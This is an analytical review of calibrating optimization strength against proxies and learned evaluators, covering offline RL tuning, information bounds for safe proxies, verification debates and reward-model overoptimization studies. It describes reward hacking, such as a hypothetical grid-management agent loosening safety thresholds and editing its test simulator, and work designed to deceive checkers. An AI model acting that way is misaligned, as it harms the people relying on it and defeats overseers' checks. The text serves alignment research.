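Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, lower each value estimate by a chosen number of standard deviations, which penalizes actions whose value is uncertain. When that number is zero, the method reduces to an older one that failed to learn a useful policy on 11 of 18 simulated robot tasks. The best setting ranged from 0.5 to 5 depending on the task. To find it, they tried four values and ran the resulting policies in the simulator. This is the usual shortcut in the field, but they acknowledged that strict offline learning rules it out.

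Tuning offline methods by running candidate policies in the real environment is awkward for the field and supports the objection. Someone who can run every candidate there could collect fresh data and learn from it directly, which would make offline learning unnecessary. The strength of this argument again depends on the budget, since a few trial runs may be enough to compare four policies but far too few to train one.

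In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine and colleagues set out to do without trial runs. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train policies from the log with many different settings.
2. Estimate from the same log how much reward each policy would earn.
3. Run only the few policies with the highest estimates.

Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies for each of several simulated tasks, including one in which a humanoid runs down a corridor guided by its own camera. Some policies only imitated the log, others imitated it but favoured logged actions with high estimated value, and a third group maximized the estimates without any constraint to stay near the log. The researchers then ran every policy for 100 episodes to see how good the estimates had been.

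For the two groups that stayed near the log, the estimates ranked the policies almost correctly, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on most tasks, where 1 is a perfect match. For the unrestrained group, the ranking was poor on the humanoid tasks. Estimates from the training process itself were worse still, and in extreme cases they ranked the unrestrained method best when it was the worst.

Logged data can therefore help a designer choose among cautious settings but may be badly misleading about loose ones. A search that includes very loose settings may well pick one, because the errors in their estimates are large and tend to make them look better than they are. The designer has to exclude those settings beforehand, for reasons that don't depend on the estimates.

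The results also suggest that, in this case, an evaluator can be good enough to choose a setting without being a better training objective, contrary to the argument from Swazinna and colleagues that a more accurate evaluator should be used for training. The estimator that Paine and colleagues used for ranking learns by the same update rule as the training algorithms, except mainly that the policy it evaluates stays fixed. Its estimates were more accurate than those from training, but that advantage probably depends on the fixed policy. If the estimator were used for training, the policy would change again, which could bring back the errors.

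Jeong and colleagues later applied the same procedure to their own caution setting in six of their 18 tasks. Tuning from the log chose the same value as tuning in the simulator in four of the six and a stricter value in the other two. Compared with the best setting, the stricter value lowered the score from 74.3 to 72.4 in one task and from 107.8 to 89.3, a loss of 17 percent, in the other. The policies that had produced the log for that second task averaged only 39.8. Two cases are too few to show that tuning from logs usually chooses too strict a value.

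### Leaving the choice to the operator

Swazinna and colleagues left the choice to the person running the system, who can see how it performs instead of having to predict it. They also thought that industrial operators would distrust a policy that behaved in unfamiliar ways, and that the operators' expertise was worth using.

Their method trains one policy that takes the caution setting as an input. At 0 the policy imitates the logged behaviour, and at 1 it maximizes predicted reward freely, so a higher number means less caution. The setting varies at random during training, mostly near the two ends, and the policy learns the whole range. The operator starts at 0, checks that the system behaves as before, and raises the setting in small steps. If performance drops or the behaviour looks wrong, the operator returns to the last good value. This takes effect at once because it requires no retraining.

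Swazinna and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from a simulated industrial plant. On 13 of them, the best setting matched or beat the best earlier method. Performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell, so stopping at the first drop is a sensible strategy.

Operators could not do the same by training a separate policy for every setting with an ordinary method. Swazinna and colleagues tried that with an earlier algorithm, MOPO, and found that policies with nearly identical settings often behaved very differently. On three datasets, they simulated an operator who loosens the restraint step by step and stops when performance first drops. With MOPO, this operator never got more than one step from the strictest setting. The single adjustable policy had lower losses on all three datasets, at 102, 71 and 59 compared with 107, 88 and 72 for MOPO.

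This is a practical answer to premise 1, because the operator only has to judge policies that are already running. But every step is an experiment on the real system, and the operator finds out that the setting is too loose by watching performance get worse.

### Recent attempts at fully offline tuning

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not removed the difficulty. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a cautious method but still sets its conservatism parameter by a grid search over seven values, from 0.1 to 10. A second parameter has eight candidate values, so the search needs some way to score 56 combinations.

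*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies policies that must earn reward while keeping a safety cost under a limit. One option is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward, but the paper notes that choosing this weight would typically require trial runs or validation data from the real environment. In its experiments, policies exceeded the limit when the weight was too small and earned less reward when it was too large.

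The paper's own method switches among several candidate weights during training, favouring those that have been doing well, and never settles on one. This achieved a better balance of reward and safety cost than fixed weights did, at several cost limits. But the method needs a numerical measure of the safety cost and a limit on it, so someone must still decide what counts as harm and how much is acceptable before the algorithm can work out the weight. The method therefore solves the calibration problem only where people already know how to measure the harm.

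The 2020 procedure has also found practical uses. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applies it to bus holding, which means keeping buses at stops so that they stay evenly spaced along a route. The system learns from records of buses that ran without such control. Its designers compared settings by the average value estimate at the end of training. The policies fell into two clear clusters, one made up of policies that had learned nothing useful. Separating working policies from failures is easier than finding the best setting, and it may be all that a bus company needs. However, the designers relied on estimates from training, which Paine and colleagues had found more prone to exaggeration.

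Choosing the evaluator remains a problem in itself. Paine and colleagues mostly used default settings for their estimator and left open how to tune it. Six years later, researchers were still developing methods for choosing an evaluator, including the one in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

### Frequent errors and catastrophes

In all these cases the errors are frequent, visible and recoverable. If a rule mislabels a third of all sentences, a researcher can see the errors in any sample of 30. A badly tuned robot in a simulator falls over, and the researcher restarts it. An operator who loosens the restraint on an industrial plant too far wastes some energy but can tighten it again.

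A catastrophe differs in each respect. Suppose a system at a certain setting causes a disaster once in 10,000 episodes, and the designers have 1,000 episodes with perfectly reliable labels. There is about a 90 percent chance that none of those episodes contains the disaster. In that case, tuning favours whichever setting looks most useful, and training teaches the system nothing about the disaster. The labels are equally useless for both purposes, so there is no crossover to find. With 100,000 episodes, the designers would almost certainly see the disaster, about ten times on average, but if those episodes took place in the real world, the designers would have caused each disaster they saw.

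For the same reason, an operator can't rely on raising the setting until performance drops, since the first drop may be the catastrophe. That strategy also assumes that performance falls gradually past its peak, as it did in the simulated plant. If smaller accidents reliably came before large ones, designers could tune or train on the smaller ones, and all the results of these experiments would apply. Designers would first need evidence that smaller accidents begin at stricter settings than large ones.

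## Why choosing a setting needs less information than writing the objective

Designers must cover everything they care about when they write an objective, but they only have to pick one number when they choose a setting. One reply to premise 2 relies on this difference, and its strength depends on whether we measure the information, the computation or the hours of human work required. Information here means how much the designers must find out or convey about the true objective, for instance in labels. Trying ten settings may take ten training runs, so calibration can save information while using more computation than a single run on a written objective.

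### Counting the trials

Suppose the designers have k candidate settings and can safely run the system at each one. An evaluator gives every run a score between 0 and 1. The designers average the scores of n runs per setting and pick the setting with the highest average. The number of runs they need follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that limits how far an average of independent scores is likely to stray from its true value:

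1. For one setting, the probability that the average is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
2. For k settings, the probability that at least one average is off by that much is at most the sum, 2k·e^(−2nε²).
3. Setting this sum to at most δ and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

With ten settings and ε = δ = 0.05, ln(400) is 5.99, and dividing by 0.005 gives about 1,200 runs per setting, or 12,000 in all. The designers can then be 95 percent confident that every average is within 0.05 of the truth. The setting they pick could still be up to 0.1 worse than the best one, because its average may be 0.05 too high while the best setting's is 0.05 too low. Halving ε would reduce that possible gap to 0.05 but quadruple the number of runs. The number of runs per setting grows slowly as settings are added. With 1,000 settings, each needs about 2,100 runs, although the total rises to 2.1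 million.

The formula has no term for the complexity of the true objective. The designers need only the scores, whether the evaluator cares about one thing or a million.

Learning an objective is different. Suppose it has d adjustable parameters, each recorded to one part in 256, so there are 256^d candidate objectives. Putting 256^d in place of k gives a number of labels that is enough to estimate how often each candidate agrees with the evaluator:

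n ≥ (d·ln 256 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

Here the designers can test every candidate on the same labels, so they don't need a new set for each one. But the number of labels they need still grows in proportion to d.

| Task, with ε = δ = 0.05 | Runs or labels |
|---|---|
| Choose among 10 settings | 12,000 |
| Learn an objective with 10 parameters | 12,000 |
| Learn an objective with 100 parameters | 112,000 |
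| Learn an objective with 1,000 parameters | 1.1 million |

By this count, calibration saves nothing if ten parameters can express the objective. Whether the evaluator's time is better spent on calibrating or on writing the objective depends on the size of the problem, as does the crossover point for labels.

The figures for learning are sufficient amounts of data, but learning often takes less in practice. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, reports in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that training InstructGPT, an early language model tuned to human preferences, took about 50,000 human comparisons. That is about four times 12,000, and far fewer than the number of parameters in such a model. Evidently the relevant d is the number of separate things the model has to learn about people's preferences, and the language model had already learned many of them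 before anyone collected a comparison.

So it can be fairly cheap to learn *an* objective, though not necessarily one that is safe to maximize.

Calibration can also take a lot of labour. If judging a run takes five minutes, judging 12,000 runs takes 1,000 hours. If the system is an agent that works for a day at a time and each run takes an hour to review, reviewing 12,000 runs takes 12,000 hours, or about six working years.

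### How many bits a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) puts a lower limit on how many bits of information about the true objective a proxy must carry to be safe to maximize. In the paper's model, the designers give the agent a proxy once, before the agent learns anything about its environment. The proxy scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The agent then learns how the environment works and maximizes the proxy without restraint. The proxy can't carry more bits about the true objective than there are in the message the designers used to convey it, and a yes-or-no judgment adds at most one bit.

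Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots, neither of which knows what anyone wants. The first is controlled by an untrained neural network and also knows nothing about the world, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and knows everything about the world, but it maximizes a randomly chosen objective and might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The first robot does much better by the true objective, and a catastrophe is any result below a threshold somewhere between their two results.

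Theorem 1 states that an agent whose average result stays above the threshold must have a proxy with at least this much information:

bits ≥ (1 / attainability) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The outcome used is the one with the highest average. V† is the threshold. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true value that results from maximizing the best objective chosen without any information. The KL divergence is between two biased coins with those chances of landing heads.

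A toy case in the paper shows where the formula comes from. Each outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designers want the agent to reach a safe outcome 90 percent of the time. The case assumes that untrained policies reach one more often, say 95 percent of the time, because they are too incompetent to cause harm.

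1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, and let chance decide which group is attainable. Each outcome then has a one-in-a-million chance, as required.
2. The agent takes the outcome in the attainable group that the proxy scores highest, so the proxy in effect names a favourite in every group.
3. The designers don't know which group will turn out to be attainable, so on average 90 percent of the favourites must be safe.
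4. A favourite picked blindly is safe one time in 1,000. Raising that to 90 percent takes at least 0.9·log₂(0.9/0.001) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.999), or about 8.5 bits.
5. The groups are independent, so the bits add up to 8.5 million.

That is about a megabyte, which is a small file, but supplying it would take at least 8.5 million yes-or-no judgments. If only one outcome in a trillion is attainable, the figure is about a terabyte. Marklund and colleagues think real cases require far more, because an outcome in their model is a whole history of observations, and any particular history is very hard to bring about. They suggest that a safe proxy for a coding agent that runs a company's software might take millions or billions of terabytes.

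One example is an agent that manages the code for a power grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks that the code passes simulated tests. The agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and pass the tests by editing the simulator. Designers can patch either flaw once they notice it, but there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

By comparison, choosing among ten settings gives the system at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. The designers get more information than that from the runs they use to make the choice, but they need only thousands of runs.

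The huge figures depend on strong independence assumptions. Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other blackout, which isn't true of real preferences. Theorem 2 relaxes this by sorting outcomes into known categories. Outcomes in the same category have the same value, and values are independent across categories. The formula then uses the attainability of the category that is easiest to reach. Marklund and colleagues argue that this attainability would still be tiny, based on the case where the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable.

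That case seems unrepresentative. "The grid runs about as well as last year" is a broad category, and some history that fits it is nearly always attainable. If the category's attainability is close to 1, the lower limit in the toy example falls from 8.5 million bits to 8.5 bits. The theorem would then no longer rule out nine bits being enough, though this doesn't prove that they would be.

Both theorems also assume that what is attainable is unrelated to what the designers value. In a power grid the two are related, because engineers make safe states easy to reach and dangerous ones hard, so being easy to reach is some evidence that a state is safe. Both theorems also concern a proxy that the designers fix at the start. Marklund and colleagues expect that a less complete proxy would be enough if the designers kept correcting it while the agent worked. The theorems support the view that writing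 a proxy that is safe to maximize takes far more information than choosing a setting, but they don't establish how much it takes for any real system.

### A proof that a useful setting exists

Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent with a restraint. It maximizes

λ · E[proxy] − KL(policy ‖ base)

where the base is an even mixture of the best policies anyone could choose without information. Here λ is the weight on the proxy, so it works like 1/β, and a larger λ means a looser restraint. According to Theorem 3, however few bits the designers can convey, there is a proxy within that limit and a λ above zero for which the agent does better on average than any uninformed policy. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in the mixture differ in true value.

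The proof builds such a proxy by multiplying the true value of each outcome by a small number η and adding random noise. A small enough η brings the information below any limit. At λ = 0 the agent follows the base. As λ starts to rise, the agent's average true value increases at a rate of η times the variance in true value among the base policies. That rate is positive, so a small enough increase in λ from zero must raise the average true value.

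It may not help much. If η is 0.01 and the policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the rate is 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004 per unit of λ, on a scale where an ideal outcome is worth 1.

This result counts against the first half of the dilemma, that restraint is unnecessary. When there are too few bits to specify a safe proxy, an unrestrained agent causes a catastrophe, while a suitably restrained one does some good. But the theorem proves only that a good setting exists. It does not give the value of λ or a way to find it, so it does not answer the other half of the dilemma, that calibration is impossible.

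It also doesn't cover every proxy. The constructed proxy's errors are random noise unrelated to the true objective, whereas the cleaning robot's sensor consistently gave full credit for hiding dirt. If a proxy favours the worse policies in the base, even a slight loosening does harm. Designers generally have to run the system to find out whether a particular proxy has a useful setting.

### Choosing from logs instead of trials

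The count of 1,200 runs per setting assumes that the designers can run the system at each setting. When they have only logs of earlier behaviour, the hardness theorem of Liu and colleagues applies. Suppose the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and V, and a method must pick a policy whose value is within ε of the best policy's, failing with probability at most δ. In the worst case, this takes at least as many logged episodes as estimating a single policy's value to within 1.5ε, failing with probability at most mδ. Here m is log₂(V/ε) rounded up, the number of rounds in the halving search that turns a selection method into an estimator. The theorem holds when ε < V/3 and δ < 1/m. The environment that makes selection hard has two more states and one more step than the one that makes estimation hard.

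The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the length of the task, as A^(H−1)/ε² for A actions and H steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.05, the earlier example of two actions at each of 21 steps would take about 420 million episodes. The number of direct runs doesn't depend on the length of the task.

The environment behind this figure is a chain. At each step, the action the old policy took least often leads onward, and every other action leads to a dead end. The new policy always takes the action that leads onward, and its value depends entirely on the reward at the end of the chain, which the log almost never contains. A loose setting can cause the same difficulty, because it lets a system do things its base policy rarely did.

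This makes premise 1 more demanding without making premise 2 more plausible. Liu and colleagues assume that the log records the reward for every step, so the designers already know how good each logged event was, but they lack evidence about where the new policy leads. Someone with a perfect written objective would have the same trouble predicting the result of an untried policy.

Selection can be much easier outside the worst case. Liu and colleagues used a standard estimator to shortlist ten policies, then chose the one with the smallest Bellman error. This gave consistently good results on simple control tasks whose logs covered all the candidates' behaviour. On the Atari games, neither the estimator nor the Bellman error consistently beat picking a policy at random.

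### Harms too rare to appear

Even with direct trials, 1,200 runs per setting provide little information about rare harms. If a harm occurs with probability p on each run, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So n runs without harm show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the harm rate is below about 3/n.

After 1,200 harmless runs, the true rate of harm could still be one in 400. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day could produce 2,500 harmful ones daily. Showing that one setting's rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million harmless runs. Showing this for ten settings at once, with 95 percent confidence overall, takes about 5.3 million harmless runs per setting. At five minutes per run, the ten settings together would take more than 4 million hours of work.

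On a scale from 0 to 1, a disaster can't score below 0, so a slightly more useful setting can score higher overall even if it causes a disaster in one run out of 100. The designers could give disasters a much lower score, such as −1,000, but that would make the range of scores about 1,000 times as wide. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the range, so they would need about a million times as many runs, or 1.2 billion per setting.

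However, people can sometimes recognize a dangerous plan by reading the code or following the reasoning, before it does any damage. How much this helps depends on whether checking work is easier than producing it.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike defended a plan for AI systems to do safety research while people check the results, arguing that checking work is generally easier than doing it. People can compare smartphones without being able to build one, and employers can judge work in less time than it takes to do. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes upwards of 1,000 hours, and four reviews take about 12. Yet separate committees agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper. If a quarter of papers get in, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5 percent of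 the time, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks, but it does show that 12 hours of checking can detect something.

He also pointed to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this evidence is selective, since NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample was the task of writing a program that eventually stops, which is trivial even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program stops.

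Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, answered that a checker doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. A checker who asks for a program that stops, and can't tell whether the one they receive does, can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Wentworth thought this would fail against an adversary, who would look for work that seems clear but isn't. He added that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to do it if a missed error meant death. Christiano replied that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either.

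Christiano mainly argued that a hidden flaw may be very hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so people could use one AI to find flaws in another's work. A commenter objected that confirming flaws one at a time does not show that none are left. Wentworth argued that the lack of known exceptions is weak evidence for Christiano's claim, because people who failed to recognize a flaw even after someone explained it would not know they had failed. Christiano suggested testing this on software, where someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

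Christiano's option of sending work back is especially useful for calibration because designers nearly always have a stricter setting to return to. They can reject any setting whose behaviour they don't understand, without proving it is dangerous. This doesn't protect them from behaviour they wrongly believe they understand. Leike also acknowledged this risk, noting that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check. He added that if people can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

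Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He thinks most of the goods in his house have faults he never noticed when he bought them, and that manufacturers have little reason to fix faults buyers don't notice. When he shops for a fridge, he can't write down a test for which fridge best serves his long-term values. He couldn't even check a supposed proof that a particular fridge was best, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right.

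The example shows that checking can be hard, but it doesn't show that producing is easier, since Wentworth can't build a better fridge either. It also partly supports the reply to premise 2. Wentworth can tell that a fridge leaks even though he can't write the objective. Similarly, a designer may be able to reject a bad setting without being able to say what the ideal system would do.

Answering the circularity objection requires examples in which judging takes less information than specifying. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives Sudoku as a task that takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Checking is quick because the rules are short and complete, so a designer could give them to a solver as its objective and would need no restraint, as premise 2 predicts. Solving a Sudoku takes a lot of computation but little information, so it is a poor example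 here. Leike's smartphones are a better one, because buyers can tell which phone is nicer to hold without being able to write down what makes it so.

Most recent measurements concern tasks that resemble Sudoku. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to advanced mathematics problems, step by step, and compared both the solutions and the checks with human judgments. On all but a few problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would be right exactly as often as its steps were correct, so the higher rate means the models caught some of their own errors.

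*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that to produce a proof, a model has to discover a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, but to check one it only has to follow a chain it already has. If there are five options at each of ten steps, there are almost 10 million possible chains, but checking one takes only ten steps.

The advantage of checking answers over producing them is less consistent for factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Sun and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested the model Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and that other work has found tasks on which models produce answers better than they check them. *The Future of Facts* maintains that the advantage does exist for facts, and that Sun and colleagues found none because the model had seen the tested facts often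 in training. Either way, a proof contains most of what a checker needs, whereas an unfamiliar fact can't be checked by reasoning alone. Judging whether a plan is harmful is often like checking an unfamiliar fact, because the plan may not reveal its effects on the world.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that researchers can now measure progress in several areas of alignment, for example by having automated systems attack a model's safeguards. For other areas, he suggested writing a scoring guide, optimizing against it, and revising it until it is hard to exploit. This builds an objective through repeated checks, and it works only if people notice when a high score is undeserved.

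## Why an evaluator that can choose a setting may fail as an objective

An evaluator that correctly judges nearly everything a system ordinarily does may still give a top score to some rare and disastrous behaviour. Training a system to maximize the score tends to find that behaviour, while comparing a few finished policies is unlikely to. How far this undermines premise 2 depends on how much more likely training is to find it.

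### Choosing a setting is weak optimization

Suppose designers train k policies at k different settings, and an evaluator picks one. Each policy has an expected cost, meaning the harm it would do in use, and no cost is negative. Then

cost of the chosen policy ≤ sum of all k costs = k × average cost

The chosen policy's cost is one term in the sum, and the other terms can't bring the sum below it. The limit holds however the evaluator chooses, even if it is biased or picks the worst policy on purpose. This limit matches Taylor's for a quantilizer with q = 1/k.

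Training against an evaluator has no such limit. In the toy case with the mistaken judge, training at β = 0.1 raised the share of bad outputs from 1 percent to 99.6 percent. If the judge had only chosen among ten policies that averaged 1 percent bad outputs, the chosen policy's share could not have exceeded 10 percent.

However, the limit is useful only if the average harm is low. If nine of ten settings do no harm and the tenth does 1,000 units of harm, the average is 100 and the limit is 1,000, which still allows the catastrophic setting. The limit protects designers only if they have another reason to believe that no candidate is catastrophic. It also loosens as candidates are added, so with 10,000 settings it rules out very little.

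### How far a learned evaluator can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true objective as a system pursues a learned evaluator harder. Their evaluators were reward models, which are language models trained on pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. Tracking the true objective with human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of those comparisons to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

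They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They used best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and reinforcement learning, almost always with a KL coefficient of zero. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score, measured from its starting level:

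best-of-n: gold = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a reflects how useful the proxy is at the start, and b how quickly it stops being useful. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

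Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model being trained mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Two sizes are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds more widely, designers could find a safe distance with a small model and use it for a larger one.

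In these experiments, the KL penalty did little except end optimization sooner. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the coefficient used in training, so Gao and colleagues compared the penalty to early stopping. They warned that this result might be sensitive to other training choices. If it is right, a good KL coefficient only stops the policy at a good distance, without making the proxy more trustworthy at any given distance, and someone still has to know what that good distance is.

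The fall in the gold score also helps show which kinds of error make an evaluator unsafe. Gao and colleagues showed that if a proxy equals the truth plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on the proxy partly selects for noise but never lowers the true score. (This may not hold if the errors have heavy tails.) They attribute most of the observed fall to responses unlike any the proxy had trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

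The experiment probably understates the problem when the target is what people want. The gold model is a flawed stand-in for that target, and Gao and colleagues did not measure the gap between them. They also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

The same pattern appears in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, and treated GPT-4's preferences as the truth. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fit these results, with half the error of a simple quadratic.

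Robotics researchers have tested premise 2 more directly by comparing an evaluator's accuracy on ordinary behaviour with its accuracy on the plans a search considers. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) studied simulated robots that plan by search. At every step, the planner generates 256 noisy variations on what a policy trained to imitate demonstrations would do. A learned scorer rates them, and the robot executes a weighted average that favours the variations with high scores. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favours them.

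In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips, and a scorer trained on those judgments agreed with held-out ones 97 percent of the time. The arm opened the drawer in all ten runs with the copied policy but in none of the 20 runs with hard search, where it pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. Follow-up tests suggested that the problem came from the 55 pairs that the researcher couldn't tell apart. Those pairs gave the scorer little information about close cases, and a search among 256 similar plans consists almost entirely of close cases.

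Another scorer, trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, was right on 88 percent of held-out pairs, but its ratings of the planner's own options had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value. Standard accuracy checks did not reveal the problem. Search still helped at every label budget when the task was to open a window. With 2,000 labels, search also became safe for the drawer task, but not for a task that involved sliding a plate.

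Even very light selection hurt performance in one of these experiments. On the plate task, with a scorer trained on 500 pairs, picking the best of four noisy actions did worse than taking a single noisy action. This doesn't contradict the limit of k times the average, because the robot chose again at each of 150 steps. In the worst case, the factor of four compounds to 4¹⁵⁰, which is more than 10⁹⁰. If designers choose a setting once, before deployment, the factor applies only once.

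### Spending trusted judgments on the setting alone

Several methods give their trusted judgments a single job, which is to decide how hard to optimize a proxy.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same purpose, such as informing or asking. They treated the average of several other automatic measures of wording and variety as the reply's true quality. Optimizing either proxy alone first raised this average and then lowered it.

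Their method works in two stages:

1. Train ten times, recording both proxy scores and occasionally the trusted score. Fit a surface that predicts the trusted score from the two proxies, and find its highest point.
2. Train again with that point as a target. The model stays as close as it can to its starting policy while bringing each proxy up to its target value and no further.

Training adjusts the weights on the proxies automatically, so the trusted score is needed only to set the two targets. The best joint target differed from the two peaks found separately, because the proxies are correlated. This method beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues gave the ordinary method ten runs to tune those weights. Targets 10 percent higher or lower did worse. A later version searched for the targets during a single run of double length, which used much less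 computation, but the range of workable targets was small enough that its first guesses may have been lucky.

The experiment shows that trusted scores can be useful for calibration alone, but it doesn't settle the dispute over premise 2. The trusted score was a formula that a computer could apply to any reply, so a team could have trained on it directly, but the comparison didn't include that. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model. It located the peak several times and used the most conservative result, which guards against noise but reduces performance somewhat.

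*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to best-of-n sampling, where the number to calibrate is n. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. It ranks the responses by proxy score and calculates which ranks each n would favour. It then finds the n at which the average true score stops rising. The same set of scored responses serves for every n, so nobody has to run the system at each one.

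Suppose, for example, that a response's true value equals its proxy percentile, except that responses in the top tenth are worthless exploits.

| Responses to choose from (n) | Average proxy percentile | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.75 | **0.49** |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Nothing in the proxy column indicates a problem. The true scores show that n = 3 is best, and a designer could learn this from a modest sample because a tenth of all responses are exploits.

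Rare exploits are harder to calibrate against. The result at n = 100 depends mostly on the top 1 percent of responses, and a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten of those. In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a gold model score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, which gave them about 10 million true scores. They suggest that a slower, more expensive model could supply the scores in practice. But a designer with 10 million reliable judgments would be well past any crossover point in the labelling experiments and should probably train on those judgments.

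HedgeTune also relies on a theorem that the average true score has at most one turning point as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose responses are worth 1 if they rank between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1 percent, and 0 otherwise. The average then rises from 0.31 at n = 1 to 0.35 at n = 2, falls to 0.12 at n = 10 and rises again to 0.63 at n = 100. The theorem does hold if true value rises and then falls as the proxy score goes up, the usual pattern in overoptimization, but a designer who relies on it is assuming something about the true objective.

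Bakshi and Bose came closest to calibrating with only a few judgments. They ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans and counted how often the scorer agreed. If it agrees half the time, it is no better than guessing, and the planner doesn't search at all. If it agrees on 75 of the 100 pairs, the implied correlation with the truth is about 0.7, and the planner searches fairly hard. These are the average true returns on two arm tasks, the drawer with two different sets of labels and the plate with one. The share of successful runs is in parentheses:

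| Method | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Hard search | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Search strength set from 100 ranked pairs | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |
| Hard search with a perfect scorer | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |

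A hundred judgments were enough to prevent the damage but not to gain anything from the scorer, since the copied policy did better in all three cases. Training on the right labels achieved more. Bakshi and Bose used half of a 500-label budget on plans that the search had produced and penalized plans on which five scorers disagreed, and the drawer score rose to 975. Calibration was safer when only a few judgments were available, but a few hundred were better used for training, which is consistent with the crossover in the labelling experiments.

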